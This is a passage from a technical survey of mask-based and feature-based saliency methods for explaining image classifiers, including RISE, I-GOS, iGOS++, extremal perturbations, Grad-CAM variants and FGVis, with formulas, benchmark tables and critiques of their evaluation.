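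Fong and Vedaldi noticed that the method failed to produce clear masks for very small objects, which they attributed to the penalties on area and variation. They tested the method with the pointing game, which counts a hit when the highest point of a saliency map falls on the labelled object. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes that often contain several objects, the method scored 37.5%, compared with 27.9% for always choosing the centre of the image and 44.5% for sliding a grey square over the picture.

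Using a coarse mask also doesn't settle whether to optimise it for deletion or preservation. Judging by eye, Fong and Vedaldi thought deletion gave better masks. They reasoned that an image always contains some evidence to remove, while raising the score of a hard image may be difficult without introducing artefacts. Chang and colleagues had preferred preservation. The two groups used different networks and different replacements for the masked pixels, and neither counted artefacts.

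### RISE and random coarse masks

A method can also use coarse masks without searching for the best one. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, show a classifier thousands of randomly masked copies of an image and record its score for each. They define a pixel's importance as the average score over the masks that leave it visible. With N masks m₁ to m_N, the estimate for pixel u is

importance(u) = Σᵢ f_c(x·mᵢ)·mᵢ(u) / (N·E[m])

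where E[m] is the average mask value. If the network's average probability for "cat" is 0.6 when a pixel on the face is visible and 0.35 when a pixel in the corner is visible, those are the two importance values. The method needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on a system whose gradients and internal layers are out of reach.

Each mask starts as a 7 by 7 grid, in which every cell independently takes the value 1 or 0 with equal probability. Bilinear interpolation, which fills in intermediate values according to distance, enlarges the grid to 256 by 256 pixels. A random 224 by 224 crop becomes the mask. Cropping shifts the cells by up to 32 pixels, so their borders vary between masks and the averaged map doesn't show a fixed grid.

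Petsiuk and colleagues give two reasons for not switching pixels on and off independently. Doing so risks adversarial effects, and it creates a larger space of possible masks, which needs more samples for a good estimate. There are 2^50,176 possible masks for a 224 by 224 image, compared with 2^49 for a 7 by 7 grid.

With 4,000 masks, each pixel is visible in about 2,000 of them. Suppose the score varies from mask to mask with a standard deviation of 0.3. The average score with a pixel visible will then typically differ from the average with it hidden by about 0.01 through chance alone. The effect of a single pixel would usually be lost in that noise, but hiding a block 32 pixels wide can change the probability by much more. Adversarial patterns are less of a danger in RISE than in a gradient search, because no optimiser selects the masks.

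To compare methods, Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the deletion and insertion scores. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in order of importance. The insertion score is the area under the curve of class probability, and higher is better. On ImageNet with ResNet-50 and 8,000 masks per image, RISE scored 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion. LIME scored 0.122 and 0.694. Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from a late convolutional layer, scored 0.123 and 0.677.

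RISE cannot show detail much finer than its 32-pixel cells. Petsiuk and colleagues also report noisy maps, especially for images with objects of different sizes, because several thousand masks are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. The sampling is slow as well. In a later comparison on one graphics card, RISE took 62 seconds per image and Fong and Vedaldi's method took 17.

### I-GOS and a better search direction

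That comparison comes from *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (Qi, Khorram and Li, 2020), which kept Fong and Vedaldi's objective but changed how the search updates the mask. An ordinary gradient describes only the effect of an infinitely small change to the current mask, so the search can settle on a poor local solution. Qi and colleagues point out that the fully blurred image is already known to score low, and that the search can use this.

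Their method, I-GOS, takes the current mask M and scales it down towards zero in S equal stages, usually 20, so that the image becomes progressively more blurred. It computes the gradient at each stage and averages them:

(1/S)·Σₛ ∂f_c(image masked with (s/S)·M) / ∂M

This average is a form of integrated gradients, an existing technique for assigning importance to pixels in one pass. It helps when the score barely moves at first and then falls steeply once much of the evidence has been removed, because the average includes the later, steeper slopes. The area and smoothness penalties still use their ordinary gradients. At each iteration, the method tries a large step and shortens it until the objective falls enough.

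Qi and colleagues could not prove that the procedure converges, and they saw it stop at local solutions in some cases. An earlier version of the paper, Qi, Khorram and Li (2019), proves that if the function is quadratic and the baseline is its optimum, the integrated gradient equals the ordinary gradient multiplied by (S + 1)/2S, where S is the number of stages. For 20 stages, this factor is 0.525. Any advantage over the ordinary gradient must therefore come from the more complicated shape of a real network's score. I-GOS needed 13 iterations on average and took about 6 seconds per image, roughly a third of the time Fong and Vedaldi's method took.

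To guard against adversarial masks, I-GOS uses a blurred replacement, TV and upsampling, and adds fresh random noise to the photograph at each of the 20 stages. Like jitter, the noise makes patterns tuned to exact pixel values less effective, because those values keep changing. In Qi and colleagues' daddy longlegs example, a full-resolution mask made without noise seemed to lower the network's confidence merely by breaking each leg, while one made with noise covered the legs completely.

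### iGOS++ and masks that must do both tasks

Khorram, Lawson and Li (2021), in *iGOS++*, give the example of a tiger beetle. Removing a few points from its legs is enough to stop the network recognising it, but the network cannot recognise a beetle from those points alone. They concluded that the mask should also have to pass the preservation test. Dabkowski and Gal had already required one mask to pass both tests, whereas Khorram and colleagues use two masks and a combination of them.

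Let M_x be the deletion mask, M_y the preservation mask and M_xy their product, pixel by pixel. The reversed mask 1 − M shows only the region that M removes. Writing f(M) for the class score of the image masked with M, the method minimises

f(M_x) − f(1 − M_y) + f(M_xy) − f(1 − M_xy) + penalties on M_xy

The first two terms train each mask on its own task, and the next two require the product of the masks to perform both tasks. The product is low wherever either mask is low, so it marks every region that at least one mask marks as important. The area penalty then shrinks this combined region.

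The separate masks proved necessary. When Khorram and colleagues only added a preservation term to I-GOS, the insertion score on ResNet-50 with a 28 by 28 grid fell from 0.599 to 0.510, and the deletion score worsened from 0.106 to 0.204. With two masks and their other changes, the insertion score was 0.728 and the deletion score was 0.093.

They also replaced ordinary TV with bilateral TV, which compares the mask with the picture underneath:

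Σ exp(−(∇I)²/σ²)·|∇M|^β

Here ∇I is the difference between neighbouring pixels in the photograph, β is 2 and σ is 0.01. Where the photograph is uniform, the exponential equals 1 and a change in the mask receives the full penalty. Where the photograph changes, the penalty falls, so the mask can have a sharp edge along the outline of a leg. Scattered marks on a clear sky or a smooth wing are still heavily penalised.

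Because σ is small, the penalty is strong only where neighbouring pixels have nearly the same value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a difference of 0.01 between neighbours reduces the penalty to 37% of its full strength, a difference of 0.02 reduces it to 2%, and a difference of 0.03 removes practically all of it. Neighbouring pixels in fur, grass or gravel often differ by more than that, so bilateral TV would do little to prevent a scattered mask there, and preventing one would depend on the other safeguards.

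### Results by mask resolution

I-GOS and iGOS++ can both search at any grid size, so they can be used to measure the effect of resolution. The table gives deletion and insertion scores for ResNet-50, averaged over 5,000 ImageNet images.

| Grid | Fong and Vedaldi (deletion / insertion) | I-GOS (deletion / insertion) | iGOS++ (deletion / insertion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 | 0.047 / 0.496 | 0.042 / 0.585 | 0.033 / 0.726 |
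| 28 × 28 | 0.115 / 0.556 | 0.106 / 0.599 | 0.093 / 0.728 |
| 7 × 7 | 0.226 / 0.600 | 0.161 / 0.663 | 0.181 / 0.733 |

For all three methods, finer masks do better on deletion and worse on insertion. Adversarial masks would produce this pattern, since they lower the score through details that mean little when shown alone. But Qi and colleagues attribute part of the pattern to the insertion test itself. The test restores whole cells at a time, so a coarse mask reveals larger connected pieces of the picture, which are easier to recognise. They conclude that a slightly lower insertion score at high resolution does not make a mask worse.

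Comparisons within a row avoid this difficulty. At full resolution, iGOS++ has a much higher insertion score than I-GOS, and its score hardly changes with grid size. But I-GOS has the better deletion score on ResNet-50 at 7 by 7, and a very slightly better one on VGG19 at 224 by 224 (0.0336 against 0.0344), although Khorram and colleagues claim superior performance for iGOS++ at all resolutions.

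Scores from different papers are not directly comparable either. RISE's insertion score on ResNet-50 was 0.727 in its own paper but 0.564 in tests by Qi and colleagues, largely because they started from a more heavily blurred image.

The clearest evidence about the penalties comes from switching them off one at a time.

| Method and network | 224 × 224 (deletion / insertion) | 28 × 28 (deletion / insertion) |
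|---|---|---|
| I-GOS, VGG19 | 0.034 / 0.525 | 0.090 / 0.570 |
| I-GOS without TV | 0.031 / 0.371 | 0.084 / 0.518 |
| I-GOS without noise | 0.056 / 0.419 | 0.087 / 0.563 |
| iGOS++, ResNet-50 | 0.033 / 0.726 | 0.093 / 0.728 |
| iGOS++ without bilateral TV | 0.025 / 0.674 | 0.081 / 0.683 |
| iGOS++ without noise | 0.049 / 0.594 | 0.090 / 0.711 |

Removing TV made I-GOS slightly better at deletion and much worse at insertion. At full resolution, the insertion score fell by 0.153, three times as much as on the 28 by 28 grid. A coarse grid thus provides some of the protection that TV provides on a fine grid. Bilateral TV shows the same trade-off between the two scores, with a similar loss of insertion at both resolutions.

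Noise also matters much more on the fine grid, as the reasoning about jitter suggests. But removing it at full resolution made the deletion score worse as well. If noise only blocked adversarial masks, removing it should have improved that score, so noise probably also helps the search find better masks.

The insertion score is a weaker check for iGOS++ than for I-GOS. I-GOS optimised only deletion, so Qi and colleagues could use insertion as an outside test. For iGOS++, Khorram and colleagues optimise preservation directly and then report the closely related insertion score. They argue that an adversarial mask is unlikely to satisfy both the deletion and preservation tasks. Wagner and colleagues' absent-class test shows that the preservation task alone does not rule out adversarial masks. Their masks had far more freedom, however, so the test does not show that iGOS++ would fail in the same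 way.

Masks optimised on a coarse grid can also fail. Both groups found that their methods work badly when the network's confidence is very low or its prediction is wrong. Khorram and colleagues show an adversarial mask found on a 28 by 28 grid for a misclassified image. The network regained its original confidence only after almost every pixel was restored.

The best grid size also depends on the pictures. Qi and colleagues ran the pointing game with VGG16 on COCO and on PASCAL VOC, another set of labelled scenes. I-GOS scored higher with a 28 by 28 grid than with a 14 by 14 grid on COCO (49.6% against 47.2%), but lower on VOC (83.6% against 85.8%). Fong and Vedaldi's method showed the same reversal.

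Khorram and colleagues' most persuasive evidence comes from chest X-rays, because they could check the explanation without using the mask. They applied iGOS++ on a 32 by 32 grid to a network trained to detect COVID-19, and in some images it highlighted a letter "R" printed on the X-ray, which Grad-CAM's 8 by 8 map was too coarse to pick out. They then blurred several X-rays until the network classified them all as normal, and used a separate text detector to find the printed characters. Restoring only the text made the network predict COVID-19 every time, including for patients who had pneumonia. After they removed the characters from the training and test images, the classifier detected 94.5% of COVID-19 cases, up from 91.9%.

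## The case for masks that are regular by construction

A smoothness penalty discourages irregular masks but does not rule them out. If an irregular pattern changes the score by more than the penalty it adds, the search will still produce it, as happened with the marks in the sky beside the pole. A stricter remedy is to search only among masks that already have a regular shape.

Fong and colleagues arrived at this remedy by criticising the 2017 objective, which uses a weight to balance the mask's area against the score. The smoothness penalty adds a third quantity, the differences between neighbouring mask values, and nothing about the network determines how the three should be weighted against one another. Suppose one pair of weights produces a mask that covers 8% of the image and scores 14, while another pair produces a smoother mask that covers 12% and scores 15. Each mask is the best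 under its own weights, so the objective can't be used to choose between them.

### Fixing the area in advance

An extremal perturbation is the mask with the strongest effect among all masks of a given size. To find one, choose an area a, as a fraction of the image, and a set M of acceptably smooth masks. Then find

m_a = the mask in M with area a that maximises f_c(masked image)

The score is now the only quantity to optimise. Repeating the search for several areas traces how the score changes as more of the image becomes visible. The final answer is the smallest area whose mask reaches a chosen threshold Φ₀:

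a* = min{a : f_c(image masked with m_a) ≥ Φ₀}

Fong and colleagues mostly used VGG16 and set Φ₀ to the raw class score of the unaltered photograph. They tried areas of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. In a finer sweep on a photograph of a porcupine, the best 15% of the image already scored higher than the whole image. Deleting about 20% lowered the score roughly as much as blurring all of it.

A gradient search needs some way to hold the mask at the chosen area. Counting the values close to 1 would require a rule for what "close" means, so Fong and colleagues sort the mask values instead. They compare the sorted list with a target r_a, which has the right number of zeros followed by the right number of ones. The area loss is the squared distance between the two:

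R_a(m) = ‖sort(m) − r_a‖²

For a mask of four pixels and an area of one half, the target is 0, 0, 1, 1.

| Mask | Sorted values | Total area | Area loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.22 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.00 |

The half-strength mask has exactly the right total but the largest loss, so the area loss also pushes values towards 0 or 1, which the older area penalty did not do. When the loss is set to keep 98% of a 224 by 224 image, completely removing the other 2% of the pixels gives a loss of zero, while a faint 2% blend over the whole image gives a loss of about 983. The older penalty treated these two masks as equal.

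The area loss has its own weight in the objective, but Fong and colleagues argue that this weight doesn't set a trade-off between two goals. It starts at 300 and doubles twice during the 1,600-step search, so the mask has to meet the area target almost exactly. Beyond that point, the weight hardly affects which mask is chosen. They claim to have removed every tunable setting from the optimisation, though choices remain outside it, including the threshold, the list of areas, the blur strength and the meaning of "acceptably smooth". This is still an improvement, because a reader can understand "the best 10% of the image" without knowing any of the weights.

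### Max-convolution

To build the smooth family, Fong and colleagues start from an auxiliary mask m̄ on a coarse grid, so their method still uses upsampling. The usual way to smooth it would be convolution, which replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbourhood:

m(u) = (1/Z)·Σ_v k(u − v)·m̄(v)

Here k is the kernel, which gives the weight at each distance, and Z is the sum of the weights. Max-convolution takes the largest weighted value instead of the average:

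m(u) = max_v k(u − v)·m̄(v)

A row of seven positions shows the difference. The kernel is 1 at the centre, 0.5 one step away and 0 beyond that, so Z is 2.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary mask m̄ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary convolution | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Max-convolution | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary convolution averages mask values, which leaves the chosen position only half visible. This averaging would work against the area loss, which pushes values away from the middle and towards 0 and 1. Max-convolution keeps the position fully visible and still gives it soft edges.

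Fong and colleagues prove that the result is as smooth as the kernel. Suppose k lies between 0 and 1, equals 1 at its centre and is Lipschitz with constant K, meaning that it never changes by more than K per unit of distance. Then m has the same property. For the proof, let v be the position that attains the maximum at u. Since m̄(v) is at most 1,

m(u) = k(u − v)·m̄(v) ≤ [k(u′ − v) + K·|u − u′|]·m̄(v) ≤ m(u′) + K·|u − u′|

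and exchanging u and u′ gives the same bound in the other direction. Taking v = u in the definition also shows that m(u) is never below m̄(u), so a 1 stays a 1.

The lemma limits how steep a mask can be, but not how fine its pattern is. With K = 0.05 per pixel, a mask could still alternate between 1 and 0.98 from one pixel to the next, and faint patterns like this make per-pixel masks misleading. The coarse grid and the area loss exclude them.

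The exact maximum is also awkward to optimise, because only the winning position receives a gradient. The method therefore uses a smooth maximum:

smax f = Σ f·exp(f/T) / Σ exp(f/T)

A very small T gives the maximum and a very large T gives the plain average. Fong and colleagues set 1/T to about 20. In the seven-position example, this setting leaves an isolated 1 almost unchanged, but an isolated 0.1 drops to about 0.055. The true maximum could never fall below the starting value, so the lemma holds only approximately for the masks the method computes.

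The printed kernel needs a correction. Fong and colleagues describe discs that are flat in the centre and then fade, but the formula in the paper is exp(max{0, z − 1}²/4), where z is the distance from the centre. That expression grows with distance and reaches 2.7 at z = 3. With the missing minus sign, it becomes

k(z) = exp(−max{0, z − 1}²/4)

which is 1 up to z = 1, then 0.78 at z = 2, 0.37 at z = 3 and 0.02 at z = 5.

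A mask made from these discs cannot pick out a single pixel, or a line thinner than a disc, without keeping some of the surroundings. Its area is also fixed, so a mask set to 20% of the image must cover that much even when the evidence occupies only 5%.

### The pointing game and the claim that no smaller mask works

The pointing game depends on where a map peaks. An extremal mask is nearly binary and has no single highest point, so Fong and colleagues had to construct one. They summed masks computed at four small areas (from 2.5% to 20% for PASCAL VOC and from 1.8% to 10% for COCO), then blurred the sum with a Gaussian whose standard deviation was 9% of the image's shorter side, or about 20 pixels on a 224-pixel image. The table gives the percentage of hits.

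| Method | VOC, VGG16 | VOC, ResNet-50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.6 | 69.6 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| RISE | 86.9 | 86.4 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
| Extremal perturbations | 88.0 | 88.9 | 51.5 | 56.5 |

Extremal perturbations beat Grad-CAM only for VGG16 on VOC, and the same is true on the subset of difficult images. Grad-CAM needs one forward and one backward pass, whereas the masks need 1,600 steps for each area. The scores also come from a blurred stack of masks, so they are weak evidence of how accurate any one mask's outline is.

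Fong and colleagues also tested the sweep itself. If a network accumulates evidence steadily, a larger optimal mask should never score lower than a smaller one. This held for 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, but they compared only areas below a*, where every mask scores lower than the full image by definition. If they used their standard six areas, any image with an a* of 5% or 10% passes automatically, because at most one tested area lies below it. The rule can fail above a*. The porcupine's score at 15% exceeded that of the whole photograph, so it must fall before the mask reaches 100%.

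The paper's most ambitious claim is that an extremal mask describes a whole family of perturbations, because *any* smaller mask would leave the score below the threshold. This follows from the definition of a*, provided that "any mask" means any mask in M. A smaller mask outside M may still reach the threshold, and it needn't be adversarial. For example, the threshold might be 10 in a row of 12 pixels where the third and ninth each add 5 to the score and the rest add nothing. A mask that can select any pixels then needs only two, while one made of blocks of at least three pixels needs six.

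The claim also requires the search to find the best mask at every area. Gradient search on a neural network does not guarantee this, and a missed solution at 5% would make a* too large. Even a perfect search would leave gaps between the tested areas. If a* is 10%, the method failed at 5% but did not try 7%. We can only claim that the search found no smaller mask of this kind among the sizes it tested.

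Fong and colleagues also applied the area loss to the channels of a network layer, where smoothness has no meaning because channels have no neighbours. One layer of GoogLeNet produces 528 channels, each of which responds to a different kind of feature, and they searched for the smallest set that preserves the class score. In their illustrated example, 25 channels were enough. This search has one free value per channel, but 528 values are still fewer than the 784 cells of a 28 by 28 grid.

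### Training a network to draw the mask

A family of masks can be defined by a trained network instead of a formula. Dabkowski and Gal trained a second network to produce masks, so the family is whatever that network can output. They argued that searching for a mask on a single image overfits to that image, and that the heavy smoothness penalty then needed blurs the result. Their network uses the same weights for every image, which makes it harder to tailor a pattern to one of them. They accepted that it could, in theory, still learn to produce adversarial masks.

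Training minimises

λ₁·TV(M) + λ₂·average(M) − log f_c(M keeps) + λ₃·f_c(M removes)^λ₄

The third term is small when the classifier recognises the class from the region that the mask keeps, and the fourth is small when it fails to recognise the class from the rest of the image. The fourth term has a weight λ₃ of 5 and an exponent λ₄ of 0.3, so a class probability of 1% outside the region still adds about 1.26 to the loss. Without the exponent it would add 0.05, and training would do little to make the generator remove the last traces of the object.

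The printed weights on the first two terms are 10 for total variation and 0.001 for the average mask value. The average cannot exceed 1, so its term can add at most 0.001 to the loss. The two weights may be swapped in the paper.

The generator extracts features from the image with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, whose weights stay fixed. At the coarsest stage, each position corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels. The generator compares the features at each position with a learned code for the requested class and suppresses the positions that don't match. Later stages add finer detail. The output mask has a quarter of the image's resolution in each direction (56 by 56 values for a 224 by 224 image). Bilinear interpolation enlarges it to full size, so the mask can't show details much smaller than four pixels.

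Early in training, the generator always marked the dominant object, whatever class was requested. Dabkowski and Gal corrected this by requesting a false class 30% of the time and then applying only the area penalty, so that an empty mask gave the lowest loss. After training on 250,000 images, the generator for ResNet-50 had a localisation error of 36.7%, compared with 46.3% for a centred box covering half the image and 34.3% for a VGG network trained on labelled boxes.

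A generator that comes so close to a trained object detector may have learned to segment objects, and its masks may depend only loosely on the classifier they are supposed to explain. Some details of the experiment suggest this. The pre-trained ResNet-50 processes the image even when the classifier under study is GoogLeNet or AlexNet. The masks for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 were very similar, with localisation errors of 36.9% and 36.7%. Both classifiers might use the same evidence, or the generator might outline the same object whichever classifier is used. AlexNet's masks were larger, and its error was 39.8%, so the generator responds to the classifier to some degree.

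Training on false classes raises another difficulty. When Dabkowski and Gal requested "Irish setter" for a photograph without one, the generator returned an empty mask. This does not establish success on the absent-class test, because the generator learned from the labels to leave the mask empty, regardless of how the classifier responds. If a classifier wrongly detects an Irish setter in a photograph of a rug, the mask will tend not to show the mistake.

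Phang and colleagues train one kind of generator against a single fixed classifier and another against a pool of 30 versions of a classifier that keeps learning from masked images, an approach they took from earlier work. They write that the two address "fundamentally different notions of saliency", because the second looks for regions that any classifier could use. With otherwise matching objectives, the localisation error was 35.7% with the fixed classifier and 33.4% with the pool. The generator trained against the pool therefore finds objects better but explains a particular classifier less.

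They also found that a generator needs little training. With ten images per class, the pooled version had an error of 38.5%, compared with 35.8% after full training. Much of the gap came from the shorter training run, since using every image for that same number of steps lowered the error by only 0.7 points. Most of what the generator needs seems to be present in the classifier's later layers. A generator that used only the first block of ResNet-50 had an error of 48.2%, while one that used the last two had an error of 36.1%.

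Phang and colleagues' generators passed a standard sanity check, which tests whether the maps change as the classifier's layers are randomised. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the generators take the classifier's internal activations as input. Randomising the layers would therefore change the maps even if the generators only segmented objects. A better test would compare classifiers known to rely on different parts of the same picture.

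### Maps built from internal features

Some methods skip the search over pixels and use the classifier's own feature maps, which record where in the image each learned feature occurs. Grad-CAM combines the maps A^k from a late layer into

S = relu(Σ_k w_k·A^k)

where relu sets negative values to 0. The weight w_k is the slope of the class score with respect to A^k, averaged over all positions in the map.

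Grad-CAM, by contrast, upsamples because it uses a late layer of the network, where the feature maps are small. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues explain in *CAMERAS* (2021) that late layers distinguish classes, while the larger early layers respond in much the same way whatever the class. ResNet's last feature maps have 7 by 7 values for a 224 by 224 image, so interpolation supplies 99.9% of the values in the final picture. Grad-CAM runs no search that could exploit the classifier, but it also never checks that the highlighted region affects the score.

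*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) shows how badly averaging the slopes can go wrong. If a feature map has the value 1 in both the top and bottom halves of the image, but the later layers use only the top, the slopes could be 2 at the top and 0 at the bottom. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole map by the average slope, which is 1, and so highlights both halves equally. Multiplying position by position would give 2 at the top and 0 at the bottom.

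To test this on a trained network, Taimeskhanov and colleagues modified VGG16 so that its final layers received nothing from the lower part of the last feature maps. As a result, a band 54 pixels high, 24% of the image, could not influence the output. The network still reached 87.0% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, meaning the correct class was among its five best guesses. Grad-CAM and several of its variants nevertheless gave positive scores to parts of the band. The fault is present before upsampling, so a sharper enlargement would not fix it. HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies position by position, is the exception among the methods they analysed.

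*Opti-CAM* (Zhang, Torres et al., 2023) keeps the weighted sum of feature maps but optimises the weights for each image. The method enlarges the combined map, multiplies the image by it and adjusts the weights to raise the class score. There is one weight per feature map, and a softmax keeps the weights positive with a sum of 1. The method can therefore only blend shapes that the network has already computed. It cannot subtract one map from another to isolate a part, and it needs no smoothness penalty.

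Zhang and colleagues report that multiplying the image by the map reduced ResNet-50's confidence by an average of 1.5% for Opti-CAM, 12.2% for Grad-CAM and 38.1% for extremal perturbations. Opti-CAM optimises something very close to this measure, and a deliberately trivial map does even better, at 0.8%. The order reverses on the insertion score, which Opti-CAM does not optimise, with extremal perturbations scoring 70.7, Grad-CAM 66.3 and Opti-CAM 62.0. Zhang and colleagues object that insertion and deletion favour small, compact maps.

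They also tested the labelled box itself as a mask. VGG16 lost 67.2% of its confidence on average when only the box was kept, and 44.0% when only the background was kept. Blanking out so much of an image produces an unfamiliar picture, which may account for part of the loss. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about the pointing game and localisation error, which are both based on the assumption that the evidence lies on the object.

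CAMERAS increases the low resolution by enlarging the photograph in seven steps to about 1,000 by 1,000 pixels and running the network on each version, which yields feature maps of up to roughly 31 by 31 values. It discards any size at which the prediction changes, averages the feature maps and the slopes over the remaining sizes, and multiplies the two averages position by position. A place with no influence on the score should therefore receive little or no weight, which avoids most of the fault that Taimeskhanov and colleagues found.

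Jalwana and colleagues reject smoothness constraints because these bring an outside influence into the map. Their example maps mark the individual knots of a chain-link fence but the larger chains of a swing. A mask made of wide discs would merge the knots. In the pointing game with ResNet-50, their method, CAMERAS, scored 94.2% on VOC and 69.9% on COCO, well ahead of both Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations. With VGG16 on VOC it scored 86.2%, below both, although they describe its performance as consistently superior. Its maps are also mostly interpolated, so detail finer than the enlarged feature maps is guesswork.

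### A single closed outline

*Extremal Contours* (2025) takes restriction furthest. Its mask is the inside of one closed curve, defined by the distance from a movable centre to the edge in each direction θ:

r(θ) = r₀ + Re Σ_k w_k·exp(ikθ), for k = 1 to K

The mask is described by two numbers for the centre, one for the basic radius r₀, and two for each wave term w_k, for a total of 2K + 3. The standard setting is K = 5, which gives 13 numbers. A penalty of Σ k²·|w_k|² discourages rapid wiggles in the outline. Such a mask can end up in the wrong place, but it cannot produce a scattered pattern.

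The formula that turns the curve into a mask has a sign error much like the one in the max-convolution kernel. For a pixel at distance ρ from the centre, the paper prints

m = 1/(1 + exp(τ·[r(θ) − ρ]))

where τ sets the sharpness of the edge. This is close to 0 inside the curve and 1 outside, although the rest of the method needs the opposite. Exchanging r(θ) and ρ corrects it.

The objective also differs from those of the other mask searches because it compares embeddings, the lists of internal values that a network computes before it assigns a class. Keeping only the selected region should leave the embedding close to that of the original image, and deleting the region should move it away. The objective does not use class scores, so the method can show what dominates the network's representation but cannot show which parts of a photograph support one class rather than another.

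The tests used a ResNet-50 and DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels, on 100 ImageNet and 100 COCO images. One measure was the share of the map that falls inside the labelled region.

| Images and network | Smooth masks of Fong and colleagues | Extremal Contours |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.806 | 0.779 |
| ImageNet, DINO | 0.758 | 0.814 |
| COCO, ResNet-50 | 0.514 | 0.602 |
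| COCO, DINO | 0.538 | 0.652 |

With so few images, the confidence intervals overlap in every row. The evidence on faithfulness, which measures whether removing highlighted regions lowers the prediction, is weaker still. For DINO on ImageNet, the paper reports 0.045 in its main results and −0.033 in its appendix, with an interval from −0.118 to 0.051. The claim that the contours stay faithful on DINO therefore has little support. The method was also slower than the smooth masks despite its small number of parameters, taking 8.6 seconds per image compared with 6.1.

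The outline must be star-convex, meaning a straight line from the centre to any point in the region stays inside the region. This excludes rings, deep notches and most curled shapes, such as a coiled snake. Several contours can cover several objects, but *Extremal Contours* reports that elongated objects remain a problem even with multiple contours. It also reports that less constrained masks do better on classes that differ only in fine detail.

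## The case for fine detail without smoothing

The earliest sign of diabetic damage to the retina is a small red dot, often only a few pixels wide in a photograph of the eye. A mask made of wide blocks or discs that covers the dot also covers the healthy tissue around it, so a reader cannot tell which of the two the classifier used. Wagner and colleagues object to smooth masks for this reason, as do Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (2022). Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a child playing a harp. Their mask keeps the harp without the child, and the classifier still recognises a harp. None of the other methods they compared separates the two.

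Wagner and colleagues also complain that the usual defences against adversarial masks depend on hand-tuned settings. This is a fair description of Fong and Vedaldi's 2017 method, but it applies less well to the fixed-area masks that Fong and colleagues published in 2019.

### How FGVis blocks new features

Wagner and colleagues' method, FGVis (fine-grained visual explanations), uses the same per-channel masks as their absent-class test, with no coarse grid, smoothness penalty or jitter. Its protection comes from the network's neurons instead.

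Each neuron in a convolutional network responds to some feature at some place in the image, such as an edge or part of an object. Its activation is the strength of that response. If a neuron is silent on the original photograph but active on the masked copy, the mask has probably added a feature. Wagner and colleagues therefore require each activation under the mask, h(e), to stay between zero and the activation on the original photograph, h(x):

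0 ≤ h(e) ≤ h(x) if h(x) ≥ 0

h(x) ≤ h(e) ≤ 0 if h(x) < 0

The bound applies in every layer except the final classification layer. Forcing the activations into this range would change the network under study, so FGVis leaves the forward pass alone and changes only the gradients. To compute a gradient, the search sends an error signal backwards from the output to the image, which shows how a small change in each neuron would affect the objective. Writing γ̄ for the signal that arrives at a neuron and γ for the signal that leaves it, the rule is

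γ = γ̄ if h(e) is within its bounds, and γ = 0 if it is not

The table applies the rule to a neuron with a relu.

| Activation on the original | Activation under the mask | Arriving signal | Ordinary gradient passes on | FGVis passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 2.3 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

A neuron that was inactive on the original photograph never passes back a gradient. If it stays inactive, the ReLU blocks the gradient, and if the mask activates it, the new rule does. The search therefore gets no information about how to activate new features.

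FGVis can still switch on a neuron by accident, because its rule does not strictly enforce the bound. Once a neuron has overshot from 2.0 to 2.3, FGVis blocks signals of either sign, including the one that would bring it back, and the rest of the network still receives 2.3. The bound also assumes that an activation of zero carries the least information, which Wagner and colleagues take from work on removing unneeded neurons from networks. That is doubtful for a neuron that responds to plain surfaces, since greying out any region could activate it without an adversarial pattern.

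The rule nevertheless worked very well on the absent-class test, in which the unprotected search had reached the wrong class every time. With the rule, the search reached it for two of the 1,000 photographs on VGG16, and for none on AlexNet, GoogLeNet or ResNet-50. Both failures had low confidence, and Wagner and colleagues suspect that those photographs contained some real evidence for the class. When the search started from a black image, it reached one of 998 classes on VGG16, one on AlexNet, and none on the other two networks.

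A search that blocked too many gradients would also pass this test, because it could not make progress towards any class. The lizard photograph suggests that FGVis does not have this problem, since the protected search produced a recognisable lizard when it was run to explain "agama". A larger gap is that the test covers only searches that build up evidence for a class. Wagner and colleagues report no similar test for the deletion task, which they used for their deletion scores and medical results.

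### What the fine masks found

FGVis had much lower deletion scores than coarser methods on ImageNet's validation images.

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| FGVis | 0.0644 | 0.0636 |
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.0980 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.1014 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.1087 |

Wagner and colleagues attribute FGVis's lead to fine detail. But FGVis searches directly for pixels whose removal lowers the class probability, which the other methods in the table do not optimise. For this comparison, it stopped once the probability had fallen below 2% of its original value. Adversarial masks lower the probability too, so a good deletion score doesn't show that the fine detail is real evidence. A low score is also possible with smoothness penalties, since the full-resolution masks of I-GOS and iGOS++ later scored even lower on ResNet-50, although on a smaller set of images.

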